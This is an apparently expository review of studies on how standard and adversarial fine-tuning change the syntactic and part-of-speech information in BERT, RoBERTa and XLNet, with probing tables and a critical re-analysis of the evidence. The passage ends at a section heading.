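Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests:

- SST: decide whether a sentence from a film review is favourable.
- MNLI and RTE: decide whether one sentence follows from another.
- QNLI: decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.
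- MRPC: decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.
- STS-B: rate how similar two sentences are in meaning.

They then froze each model and trained linear probes for part-of-speech, semantic and chunk tags, on single layers and on the whole network. They probed the pretrained models in the same way as a baseline. They fine-tuned each model three times with identical settings, but their tables don't show how much the runs differed.

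After fine-tuning, probes on BERT were as accurate as before up to about layer 9. Accuracy then fell, most of all for SST and QNLI. For MNLI, the decline began earlier, between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the decline began around layer 5 and was much steeper, reaching more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. Even so, accuracy at the best layer of each fine-tuned model was within 2% of the pretrained baseline, so most of the information was still available in lower layers.

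The upper layers kept more grammatical information after fine-tuning on STS-B, RTE and MRPC than after fine-tuning on SST, QNLI and MNLI. Durrani and colleagues suggest that this is because the first three tasks rely more on linguistic knowledge. But those tasks also have only a few thousand training examples each, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for the others. A model trained on more examples usually gets more updates and can move further from its pretrained weights, so the amount of training may explain the difference just as well.

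The results for BERT agree with those in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020). Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, dependency parsing and SQuAD, a reading test in which the model marks the answer to a question in a passage. They then probed it for eight kinds of linguistic information. After MNLI, probing accuracy fell by 0.17 points for part of speech and 0.51 for dependency labels, both within the variation of about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs. After SQuAD, it fell by 1.52 and 2.49 points. Merchant and colleagues describe all the effects as small and comparable to the variation between runs, but the falls after SQuAD are two to four times that variation.

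### The move towards lower layers

In RoBERTa and XLNet, fine-tuning also changed which layers the top-ranked neurons were in. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on SST and XLNet on QNLI, many more of the salient neurons for chunking came from the lower layers and fewer from the upper ones. BERT's salient neurons stayed spread across the network.

Durrani and colleagues describe this as neurons being relocated, but the neurons stay in place and only their ranking shifts. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model assigns new weights, and if the upper layers have become less useful for chunking, lower-layer neurons replace upper-layer ones in the ranking. Those lower-layer neurons may have encoded the same information all along. The shift therefore confirms the layer-by-layer results but is not independent evidence that more neurons have come to encode grammar.

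### Top and bottom neurons for chunking

The clearest sign of a change in how the information is distributed comes from comparing the two ends of the ranking. For each pretrained and fine-tuned model, Durrani and colleagues ranked all 9,984 neurons for chunking and took the top 10% and the bottom 10%, about 1,000 neurons each. The table shows the accuracy of probes retrained on these sets, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on SST:

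| Model | Top, before | Bottom, before | Top, after SST | Bottom, after SST | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.7 | 92.3 | 94.3 | 91.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa | 94.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 | 60.7 | 2.3 | 33.4 |
| XLNet | 94.2 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 39.7 | 1.9 | 54.1 |

Before fine-tuning, even the lowest-ranked neurons were almost enough to identify chunks, so each model held the information across many neurons. After fine-tuning on SST, BERT's figures each fell by only 0.4 points. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the top neurons still gave about 94%, so these models had not simply lost the ability to identify phrases, but the bottom neurons could no longer identify chunks as well as before. Durrani and colleagues conclude that the information had become more localised, meaning that a probe could now find it only in some neurons rather than in almost any of them.

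Their 2023 article gives much smaller changes for the same comparison. These are the accuracies for the bottom 10% of neurons in both publications:

| Fine-tuned on | RoBERTa, 2021 | RoBERTa, 2023 | XLNet, 2021 | XLNet, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained) | 92.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.0 |
| QNLI | 82.2 | 90.7 | 33.3 | 79.4 |
| MNLI | 82.1 | 89.5 | 44.5 | 85.0 |
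| RTE | 88.2 | 90.9 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
| SST | 60.7 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 80.3 |
| STS-B | 79.8 | 88.9 | 83.8 | 89.9 |

The new chunking figures point in the same direction, but XLNet's drop after fine-tuning on SST is about 12 points instead of 53, and RoBERTa's is about 9 instead of 32. Durrani and colleagues don't comment on the difference where they present the new figures. Their part-of-speech results after fine-tuning are nearly identical in both publications. With the bottom 5% of neurons, XLNet's score falls from 91.2% to 35.2% after SST, and RoBERTa's ends at 60.4%. Fine-tuning on SST therefore seems to concentrate grammatical information in these two models, but the size of the effect for chunking is uncertain.

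### How much of the network became less redundant

The bottom 10% is a small and unusual part of the network, with 1,000 neurons that would fill only about one and a third layers. If fine-tuning had removed the grammatical information from only the last two layers, LCA's bottom 10% could consist entirely of neurons from those layers. The retrained probe would then fail, even if the other eleven layers were as redundant as before. The steep decline that Durrani and colleagues found in the upper layers of RoBERTa and XLNet makes this explanation of their results plausible.

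If accuracy with a random 10% of neurons also fell sharply after fine-tuning, the loss of redundancy would extend across the network. If it barely changed, the loss would be confined to certain layers. The published comparison with random neurons covers only the pretrained models, so it doesn't show which is the case.

Problems with the probe may also explain some of the lowest scores. After QNLI, XLNet's bottom neurons gave 10.3% accuracy on part of speech. Giving every word the most common tag would probably do better, since that scored 14.3% on Dalvi and colleagues' English data. The lower score suggests that training the probe went wrong, perhaps because the neurons had very small values and the penalties kept the probe's weights from growing large enough to compensate. If so, the neurons could still encode part of speech in a form that this probe couldn't use.

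It is also unclear why fine-tuning changed BERT less. Durrani and colleagues argue that pretrained BERT stores information more redundantly and in neurons that serve several properties, so fine-tuning is less likely to destroy it. This explanation fits XLNet but fits RoBERTa less well. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's bottom neurons did at least as well as BERT's, with 92.5% against 92.3% on chunking and 95.3% against 94.9% on part of speech. By this measure the two models started out equally redundant, but only RoBERTa lost that redundancy during fine-tuning.

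Durrani and colleagues looked for further support by removing six of the twelve layers. On MNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.4% without its top six layers and to 61.6% without its bottom six. BERT's fell from 84.0% to 81.2% and 78.4%, respectively. They take this to mean that RoBERTa depends on linguistic information in its lower layers, while BERT can also use such information in its higher layers. But removing the lower layers also removes everything else they compute, and it gives the upper layers a kind of input they never received in pretraining. On QNLI, XLNet and BERT both lost 7.4 points without their bottom layers, although fine-tuning on QNLI had concentrated XLNet's linguistic information in the lower layers far more than BERT's.

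### When the task is itself grammatical

Training a model to tag parts of speech directly favors preserving its part-of-speech neurons, while training it to classify sentiment does not. When Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on dependency parsing, its vectors changed from about layer 5 upwards, whereas fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD mainly changed the top layers. The parser's score for encoding phrase structure rose by 4.35 points, and its score for encoding semantic relations between words fell by 2.53.

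*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) found a similar contrast between part-of-speech tagging and MRPC. Fine-tuning on either task changed BERT's top layers more than its lower ones, but tagging had the larger effect. The experiment used two kinds of probe for the semantic classes of words. One was trained on the pretrained model's vectors and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model, and the other was trained on the fine-tuned vectors. If only the first probe fails, the information is still there in a different form. The comparison showed that most of what BERT had learned about words in context survived fine-tuning.

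This matters for the neuron study by Altinisik and colleagues, who fine-tuned their models on part-of-speech tagging before analysing part-of-speech neurons. BERT's stability after SST doesn't show how much its neurons change when it is fine-tuned on the property being studied. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, likewise caution that gains and losses in probing accuracy after fine-tuning need careful interpretation.

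### The pretrained model as a third arm

A comparison of standard and adversarial fine-tuning needs the pretrained model as a baseline, because the difference between the two fine-tuned models doesn't show how either one changed. Suppose the bottom 10% of neurons give 60% accuracy after standard fine-tuning and 80% after adversarial fine-tuning. If they gave 92% in the pretrained model, both kinds of fine-tuning concentrated the information in fewer neurons, but adversarial training did so less. If they gave 60%, standard fine-tuning left accuracy unchanged and adversarial training spread the information across more neurons.

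The choice of model affects what such a comparison can detect. BERT's bottom neurons lost only 0.4 points on chunking after fine-tuning on SST, so there was almost no loss for adversarial training to prevent. RoBERTa and XLNet lost more, even by the smaller figures from 2023, so an effect could be larger in those models.

Researchers should also apply the pretrained model's neuron ranking to both fine-tuned models, in addition to ranking each model's neurons again. Durrani and colleagues ranked every model separately, so the bottom 1,000 neurons before and after fine-tuning were not necessarily the same. Using the same list for every model would show whether particular neurons had lost their information.

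Probing results also depend on the text used. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's vectors less on sentences unlike those in the training task. Part-of-speech probes usually run on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, so they may understate how much training a classifier on film reviews changes the way it encodes such reviews. Tagging a sample of reviews and probing all three models on it would show whether this happens.

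## Syntax in whole layers after adversarial fine-tuning

Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on four text-classification datasets, once in the standard way and once with embedding-space adversarial training. They ran the same tests on both versions and on the original pretrained BERT. Two of the datasets contain sentences about films. On Movie Reviews (MR), the model decides whether an opinion is favourable, and on SUBJ, whether a sentence expresses an opinion or describes facts. On AG News, the model sorts news items by topic, and on DBpedia, encyclopaedia entries by the kind of thing they describe.

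The two versions were about equally accurate on these tasks. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that both lose some of the syntax BERT learned in pretraining, but that the adversarial version loses less. They looked for indirect signs of this in the models' word predictions and responses to shuffled text, then tested grammar directly, but did not examine individual neurons in any of these tests.

### Hidden words and shuffled words

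The first test measures how much fine-tuning changes BERT's predictions of hidden words. The adversarial models' predictions stayed closer to the original BERT's than the standard models' did. This measure reflects more than syntax, because a model trained on news might start to predict more news vocabulary while its grammar stays intact. A model that had learned nothing from fine-tuning would also score perfectly, but the adversarial and standard models had similar task accuracies, which rules that out here.

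The second test shuffles the words of each example and measures how often the model still classifies it correctly. On SUBJ, the standard model got 81.21% of the shuffled sentences right and the adversarial model 72.62%, which means that the adversarial model relies more on word order. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when its word vectors shift slightly, so it is surprising that this model changed its answers more often when the words were shuffled. Its accuracy was still more than 20 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so most of its decisions didn't need the order.

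Greater sensitivity to word order could explain why adversarial training sometimes improves accuracy. *Out of Order* (2020) tests this idea more directly by first training RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two random words swapped, then fine-tuning it on ordinary tasks. The extra step made the model more sensitive to word order and improved its results on GLUE and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. It used no adversarial perturbation, so sensitivity to word order may be useful however a model acquires it. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) argues, however, that such models still classify shuffled text well above chance, and proposes training them to recognise scrambled input as invalid.

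How much a model gains from word order also depends on the task. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), accuracy fell only slightly when researchers fine-tuned models on shuffled versions of QNLI and of QQP, a set of question pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. Word order in the fine-tuning data mattered much more for RTE and for judging whether sentences are grammatical. The experiments also suggest that a model can learn the word-order information it needs from fine-tuning, even if its pretraining text was scrambled. A drop on shuffled SUBJ sentences therefore suggests that the model uses order, but it doesn't show whether the model kept this ability from pretraining or learned it again.

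### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of "A teacher wasn't insulted by Julie" and "A teacher wasn't died by Julie". They hid the word that differs, used BERT's word-prediction layer to score both candidates, and counted the pair as correct if the grammatical one scored higher. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The method works only if both candidates are single entries in BERT's vocabulary, so they left out pairs with rarer words.

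They used two tests from Marvin and Linzen's 2018 collection and six from BLiMP, a 2020 benchmark by Warstadt and colleagues. The tests include anaphora agreement, in which a pronoun has to match the noun it refers to, as in "the girls hurt themselves" rather than "herself", and irregular verb forms, such as "broken" and "broke".

The adversarial models did better than the standard ones on three of the four datasets and about equally well on DBpedia. The largest gain was in anaphora agreement after training on AG News, where the standard model scored 65.00% and the adversarial one 90.68%, a difference of 25.68 points. The paper's abstract gives the advantage as "up to 38%", which must be a relative figure, although these two scores work out to a relative gain of nearly 40%. The paper also reports improvements of 21% in anaphora agreement on SUBJ and almost 12% in irregular forms on MR.

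The original BERT had the best score in most of the tests. Where a fine-tuned model beat it, the margin was usually small, which fits the idea that adversarial training slows the loss of syntactic information rather than adding more. However, the selection of tests favours the original model. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept only the BLiMP tests on which the original BERT was at least 70% accurate, which excluded the phenomena where fine-tuned models had the most room to overtake it.

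Island effects are an exception. English speakers can say "Anna met the man who sold the car", but they can't ask "What did Anna meet the man who sold?" A clause that blocks such questions is called an island. On this test the fine-tuned models scored substantially higher than the original BERT. It isn't obvious why training a model to sort news or film reviews would teach it about islands, so the scores probably reflect something besides grammar, such as a change in which words the model generally rates as likely. The same could be true of some of the other gains.

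BLiMP also has weaknesses. Its 67 sets of 1,000 pairs come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for producing sentences that vary little in structure and have implausible meanings. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that gathered English BLiMP scores from 25 papers, found that models rank in much the same order on every phenomenon. Wins on six BLiMP tests are therefore weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

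### Probes on the last layer

Ebrahimi and colleagues next trained linear probes on the vectors from each model's last layer, using a corpus of English web text with annotated dependency trees. The probes predicted a word's part of speech, the relation between two linked words, or the word that a given word depends on. The last task, dependency parsing, is scored by the share of words for which the probe makes the correct prediction.

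| Model | Part of speech | Dependency label | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 94.70 | 92.07 | 79.29 |
| DBpedia, standard | 93.62 | 90.54 | 74.85 |
| DBpedia, adversarial | 93.90 | 91.17 | 76.39 |
| SUBJ, standard | 92.67 | 89.72 | 72.73 |
| SUBJ, adversarial | 93.33 | 90.57 | 74.78 |
| AG News, standard | 91.74 | 88.22 | 69.74 |
| AG News, adversarial | 93.07 | 89.78 | 73.97 |
| MR, standard | 90.86 | 87.53 | 66.59 |
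| MR, adversarial | 93.31 | 90.32 | 74.19 |

In all 12 comparisons, the adversarial model scores higher than the standard one, and the original BERT scores higher than both. The largest gain from adversarial training is 7.60 points, in parsing on MR (from 66.59 to 74.19). This is a relative gain of 11%, the figure given in the abstract. For part of speech, the gains range from 0.28 points on DBpedia to 2.45 on MR.

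Measuring the parsing scores from the original BERT's 79.29 makes the pattern clearer:

| Dataset | Points lost, standard | Points lost, adversarial | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 4.44 | 2.90 | 35% |
| SUBJ | 6.56 | 4.51 | 31% |
| AG News | 9.55 | 5.32 | 44% |
| MR | 12.70 | 5.10 | 60% |

Models lost almost three times as much syntax in standard fine-tuning on MR as on DBpedia, but the syntax losses were much closer together with adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore helped most where standard fine-tuning did the most damage. This makes DBpedia less of an anomaly, since standard fine-tuning removed little syntax there and so left little for adversarial training to preserve.

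The probes and the minimal pairs may measure different things, so they may not be two confirmations of one result. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared syntactic probes with BLiMP accuracy across 32 pretrained models and found that the probes did not explain how well the models did on minimal pairs. The largest gains in Ebrahimi and colleagues' data were also on different datasets, AG News for anaphora agreement and MR for parsing.

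### Layer by layer

Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated the parsing test on every layer and found that all the models did best at the eighth of BERT's 12 layers, where the adversarial models were ahead of the standard ones by more than one point. Accuracy then fell towards the last layer in every model, but most steeply in the standard ones, so the gap widened to 4.2 points on AG News and 7.6 on MR.

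At the eighth layer, the adversarial DBpedia model scored 86.30, 1.4 points above the original BERT. This is a second exception to the pattern that the original scores higher. The difference is small and comes from a single model, but it means preserved syntax can't be the whole explanation.

Most of the syntax that the standard models seem to have lost is therefore still available a few layers lower. The main result concerns the last layers, where a classifier's vectors adapt most to its task. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe adversarial training as preventing these layers from specialising too much. That explanation fits the evidence better than a general loss of syntax does, and it is consistent with Durrani and colleagues' finding that probes on the best layer of a fine-tuned model come close to the pretrained baseline.

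Merchant and colleagues studied the syntactic abilities of fine-tuned models a year before Ebrahimi and colleagues, who write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had done so. Merchant and colleagues concluded that most of BERT's linguistic structure survives standard fine-tuning. They called this surprising, because earlier error analyses had shown that fine-tuned models often rely on simple pattern matching instead of syntax. The models that Ebrahimi and colleagues probed may likewise encode syntax without using it.

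### Probe accuracy and probe complexity

A powerful probe can learn a good deal of grammar itself, so a difference between two models might depend on the size of the probe. To check this, Ebrahimi and colleagues followed a proposal by Pimentel and colleagues and plotted parsing accuracy against probe complexity. Their probe first transforms a word's vector $h$ into

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(UV^{\top}h)$$

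where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices with 768 rows and $r$ columns each. The number $r$ controls the complexity. With $r = 1$, everything the probe learns about a word has to pass through a single number, and the two matrices have 1,536 weights. With $r = 100$ they have 153,600.

At every probe size $r$ tested, probes were most accurate on the original BERT, less accurate on the adversarial models, and least accurate on the standard ones. This ranking therefore doesn't depend on a particular probe size. It could still reflect how easily the probes recognise individual words. Random control tags like those of Hewitt and Liang would help to check this, but the paper doesn't report any.

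### Whether a few words take over the sentence

Ebrahimi and colleagues trace the loss of syntax to the weights in self-attention. When one or two words, such as "stunning" in a film review, are enough to solve the task, standard fine-tuning can give them more and more weight until they dominate every vector in the sentence. The vectors for the other words then become harder to tell apart and encode less about the structural relations between those words. On this account, adversarial training limits the influence of any single word.

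One way to test this is to see how much of a sentence's representation a model can do without. At each layer, a sentence of $n$ words forms a matrix $h^l$ with $n$ rows and 768 columns. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites this matrix as a sum of simpler ones, sorted by size, and keeping only the first $r$ gives

$$\mathrm{SVD}_r(h^l)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

With $r = 1$, all the word vectors become multiples of one shared vector. For example, if two words have the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1), the approximation keeps the first and turns the second into (0, 0). The vectors (3, 0) and (1, 0) would stay unchanged, because they already point the same way.

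Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the output of one layer with a rank-1 or rank-2 approximation, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured accuracy on the classification task. The adversarial models lost more accuracy than the standard ones, most clearly in the middle layers. They concluded that adversarial models have more complex representations that encode more information.

The drop in accuracy implies that the adversarial classifiers depend on differences between words that one or two directions can't capture, since losing information that a model encodes but ignores wouldn't affect its answers. The experiment is one of the few in the study that concern information a model uses, but it doesn't identify that information, which could be syntax or simply evidence from a larger number of words.

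The second analysis measures influence between words directly. For the words $i$ and $j$ and layer $l$, the score is

$$S^l_{ij}=\left\lVert\frac{\partial \lVert h^l_i\rVert}{\partial x_j}\right\rVert$$

where $x_j$ is the starting vector of word $j$. The score is high if a small change to word $j$ at the input has a large effect on the length of word $i$'s vector at layer $l$. It misses any change that turns the vector without making it longer or shorter.

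To turn these scores into a tree, Ebrahimi and colleagues made the most influential word the root. An algorithm then gave every other word one parent, choosing the tree with the highest total influence. Suppose that "stunning" is the root in "a stunning film", and that its influence is 0.7 on "film" and 0.6 on "a". If the influence of "film" on "a" is 0.4, the best tree links both words directly to "stunning", for a total of 1.3. If the two influences on "a" were swapped, "a" would be linked to "film" instead, and the tree would have two levels below the root.

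A tree dominated by one word is flat, with many branches from that word. At every layer, the adversarial models produced deeper trees with fewer branches than the standard models did. In three example sentences from film reviews, the adversarial model's trees had depths of 2, 3 and 2. The standard model's trees all had a depth of 1, with every other word attached directly to a single word ("tentative", "stunning" or "price").

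Deeper trees are more like the trees linguists draw, but the resemblance may be only in depth. Ebrahimi and colleagues deliberately avoided matching the influence trees to any linguistic theory, so we don't know whether the links join verbs to their subjects or unrelated words. A random tree would also usually be deeper than a flat one.

They also summarised each influence graph with a single number, the largest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix that records how strongly the words are connected. For a given total weight, this number tends to be higher when the connections concentrate on a few words. For example, if four words have a total connection weight of 3, the eigenvalue is 4 when one word has a link of weight 1 to each of the other three, and 2 when all six possible links have a weight of 0.5. The standard models had higher values than the adversarial ones, which stayed closer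 to the original BERT. On every dataset except DBpedia, the fine-tuned models moved further from the original in the last three layers, much as they did in the parsing test.

These analyses agree that a few words matter more in the standard models. This may not cause the loss of syntax, because both could result from the last layers adapting more strongly to the task. An experiment could test this by penalising dominant words directly during standard fine-tuning and measuring whether parsing accuracy recovers.

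### Tuning and chance

Ebrahimi and colleagues tuned the perturbation radius on one of the grammatical tests they report and fine-tuned each model only once. Both choices make their numbers less certain.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, show how misleading a single fine-tuning run can be. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. They then tested the models on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs that tests whether a model relies on simple word matching. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though both use the same words. On pairs of this type, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

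Minimal pairs may have a similar problem. Training on AG News doesn't reward a model for predicting "themselves" correctly, so two standard runs with equal accuracy on news topics could differ widely in anaphora agreement. The standard model's 65.00% may be typical of such runs or unusually low.

The probing results are probably more stable. Merchant and colleagues saw probing scores vary by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, and the parsing gains on AG News and MR are six and eleven times as large, respectively. They used different models and tasks, and scores at the last layer may vary more, but chance alone is unlikely to explain gains this large. The part-of-speech gain of 0.28 points on DBpedia could easily be noise.

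A probe on a whole layer also uses all 768 dimensions at once, so the gains could come from small changes in most of them or large changes in a few. Distinguishing these cases requires an analysis of neurons, like the one in which Altinisik and colleagues report "more specialized" neurons.

### Related and contrary results

Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of tests since 2021, but other experiments are relevant to the conclusion. In *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, which appeared a few months before the study, Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI with three adversarial methods and tested it on other datasets without further training. The methods were FreeLB, the widely used one mentioned earlier; VAT, which adds a smoothness penalty like that of LDS; and TAT, their own, which pushes each example towards a wrong answer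 that the model often gives.

| Test set | Standard | FreeLB | VAT | TAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 55.4 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| SNLI | 80.1 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| SciTail | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| MedNLI | 43.2 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

All three methods improved accuracy on HANS, where success requires attention to sentence structure, as we would expect if the models kept more syntax and used it. Adversarial training also raised the score on CoLA, a dataset of judgements about whether sentences are grammatical, from 54.7 to between 58.2 and 59.1.

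The gains aren't specific to syntax, though. They were even larger on MedNLI, which is difficult mainly because it consists of medical text. Adversarial training may make models better at handling unfamiliar data in general, including HANS. The gains on HANS could also be due to chance. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on one of the six main HANS categories varied between 5% and 55% from run to run. If the categories count equally, that variation could change the overall score by about eight points, which is more than the gain from FreeLB or VAT. Pereira and colleagues don't report how much their runs varied.

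*How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues the opposite, that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget more of its pretraining than standard fine-tuning does. Adversarial examples are unlike the pretraining text, so learning to handle them should pull the model further from its starting point. Adversarial fine-tuning also often takes several times as many updates. In the paper's IMDB experiments, the distance between the parameters of the fine-tuned and pretrained models kept growing during adversarial training, and it was larger when the loss gave more weight to resistance to attack.

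Their remedy, RIFT, adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping its features predictable from those of the pretrained model. With this term, BERT's accuracy on IMDB rose from 74.8% to 77.2% under one word-substitution attack and from 68.3% to 70.1% under another. Accuracy on unaltered reviews hardly changed, from 78.1% to 78.3%. Keeping more of what BERT learned in pretraining seems to help a model resist attacks, which suggests that ordinary adversarial fine-tuning had lost something useful.

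Dong and colleagues' results conflict with those of Ebrahimi and colleagues less than they seem to. Dong and colleagues trained against mixtures of synonyms' vectors, which can lie much further from the original word's vector than a small ball around it allows. On IMDB, they also gave the term that penalises changed predictions ten times the weight of the ordinary loss. They measured distance between parameters, which they call an imperfect proxy for a change in what the network computes. A model could encode the same syntax after a large change in its parameters, or lose syntax after a small one. Mild perturbations may preserve syntax while strong ones destroy it. Probing models for syntax across a wide range of perturbation strengths would settle this, but neither group did so.

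*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023), which proposes an attack on BERT's contextual vectors, still describes the source of adversarial training's accuracy gains as an open question.

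## Part-of-speech neurons after adversarial fine-tuning

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured syntax in whole layers, which doesn't show whether it depends on hundreds of neurons or on a few. Altinisik and colleagues examined individual neurons in BERT with linguistic correlation analysis (LCA). They report that embedding-space adversarial training makes neurons more specialised in single parts of speech. They conclude that this specialisation is why their adversarial sentiment classifiers generalised better. The evidence for it comes mainly from about 70 words per model, and none of it comes from the sentiment classifiers.

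### From a tagger to a match rate

Altinisik and colleagues considered sentiment unsuitable for analysing words, because the same word can occur in both favourable and unfavourable reviews. They therefore also fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech in the Penn Treebank. They trained three versions, one with standard fine-tuning and two with embedding-space adversarial training, one with LDS and one with PGD-AT.

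For each tag, they used LCA to pick the top five neurons, then listed the words in the test data on which these neurons had the highest values. The match rate is the share of listed words that carry the tag. For VBZ, the tag for verbs such as "explains", four of the ten words on standard BERT's list match, so the match rate is 40%.

Altinisik and colleagues describe the check in two ways. In the main text, they compare the list with the words that have the tag in the test data. In the caption to their word lists, they define a word's actual tag as the one it has most often in the training data. The two rules can give different results for a word like "accounts", which may be a verb in one test sentence but is usually a plural noun in the training data.

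They also don't say how many words each neuron contributes or why they chose these eight tags out of about 45. The eight include no noun tags, although nouns are among the most common words in newspaper text.

### Results for eight tags

The table gives the number of matching words and the length of each list:

| Tag | Standard BERT | LDS | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| JJ (adjective) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
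| JJR (comparative adjective) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| MD (modal verb) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| VBD (past-tense verb) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| : (colon or semicolon) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| VBZ (third-person singular present verb) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 7 of 9 (78%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| RB (adverb) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
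| VBG (gerund or present participle) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 14 of 18 (78%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| All eight, added up | 33 of 71 (46%) | 40 of 76 (53%) | 48 of 73 (66%) |

PGD-AT has a higher match rate than standard BERT on six tags and a lower one on two. LDS has a higher rate than standard BERT on four tags, the same rate on two and a lower rate on two. The totals in the last row weight tags with long lists more heavily. If every tag counts equally, the averages are 45% for standard BERT, 48% for LDS and 58% for PGD-AT, so most of LDS's advantage over standard BERT disappears.

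The match rates also lack a chance baseline, which would differ a lot between tags. English has thousands of adjectives, so even a random list of words would contain some. It has only about a dozen modal verbs, and very few punctuation marks have the colon tag. Three matches out of five for colons are therefore more impressive than six out of ten for adjectives.

### The words behind the counts

Altinisik and colleagues print the word lists for five of the eight tags. These are four of them, in alphabetical order:

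| Tag | Standard BERT | LDS | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| JJ | Aktiebolaget, away, equal, explain, Giants, little, live, Nelson, Rae, rung, skyrocketed, Springs, what, What, Who | added, Aktiebolaget, cardboard, Dallara, Do, equal, least, little, most, plummeted, policies, said, securities, told, What | away, bright, cold, green, high, same, skyrocketed, strong, what, What |
| VBZ | And, automatic, begins, evil, explains, indicates, Previously, reckless, reflects, teenage | adds, And, denies, erodes, explains, indicates, resembles, runs, trains | accounts, adds, agrees, And, begins, believes, has, indicates, is, refuses |
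| MD | associated, bright, denied, required, severe | apart, fallen, might, must, shall | apart, expected, fallen, might, shall |
| VBD | began, bothered, mixed, notched, restored | become, buy, exist, expire, face | become, disagree, exist, expire, face |

The adjective lists support the claim of more specialised neurons. PGD-AT's list contains "bright", "cold", "green", "high", "same" and "strong", while standard BERT's is full of names and question words.

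Other results depend on how one or two words are classified. PGD-AT's 9 of 10 for VBZ is possible only if "accounts" counted as a verb. LDS scored 7 of 9, so "And" and one verb-like word failed the check. The verb-like word was most likely "trains", which can also be a plural noun. If it had counted, LDS would have scored 8 of 9, almost the same as PGD-AT. For comparative adjectives, PGD-AT's 7 matches out of 13 words include both "higher" and "Higher". Treating them as one word lowers the score to 6 of 12.

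### What so few words can support

If every word were an independent observation, the difference between standard BERT (46%) and PGD-AT (66%) would be statistically significant in a two-proportion test (p ≈ 0.02). For LDS, the p-value would be about 0.46.

The words in each list aren't independent, though, because only five neurons produce the list and words that give the same neuron a high value tend to resemble each other. For past-tense verbs, all five words match in standard BERT and none match in either adversarial model, but these five words may reflect the behaviour of just one or two neurons.

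A more cautious analysis treats each tag as one observation. If every tag were equally likely to rise or fall, at least six out of eight would move in the same direction 29% of the time. The average gain from PGD-AT is 13 percentage points with a standard error of 19, which is consistent with no gain. Past-tense verbs cause much of this uncertainty. Without them, the average gain would be 29 points with a standard error of about 11. But it would be unfair to drop a tag for contradicting the pattern without an independent reason to distrust it.

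These calculations also assume that the three models are typical of their training methods, although Altinisik and colleagues report only one run of each.

Variation between runs is a particular concern because the perturbations may have been very small. Altinisik and colleagues give a very small limit for embedding-space training in general and no separate limit for the taggers. As the perturbations shrink, the term that LDS adds to the loss approaches zero and the term that PGD-AT adds approaches the ordinary loss, so both methods become close to standard training. Yet the adversarial models' lists for modals and past-tense verbs share no words with those of standard BERT.

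The two adversarial models resemble each other more than either resembles standard BERT. Across the five published lists, LDS and PGD-AT share 18 words, while standard BERT shares 12 with LDS and 13 with PGD-AT. For modals and past-tense verbs, the two adversarial lists share four words out of five. The perturbations could have caused this similarity, but so could anything else the two models shared with each other and not with standard BERT, such as a random seed or the number of training steps.

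### Past-tense verbs and the sign of a weight

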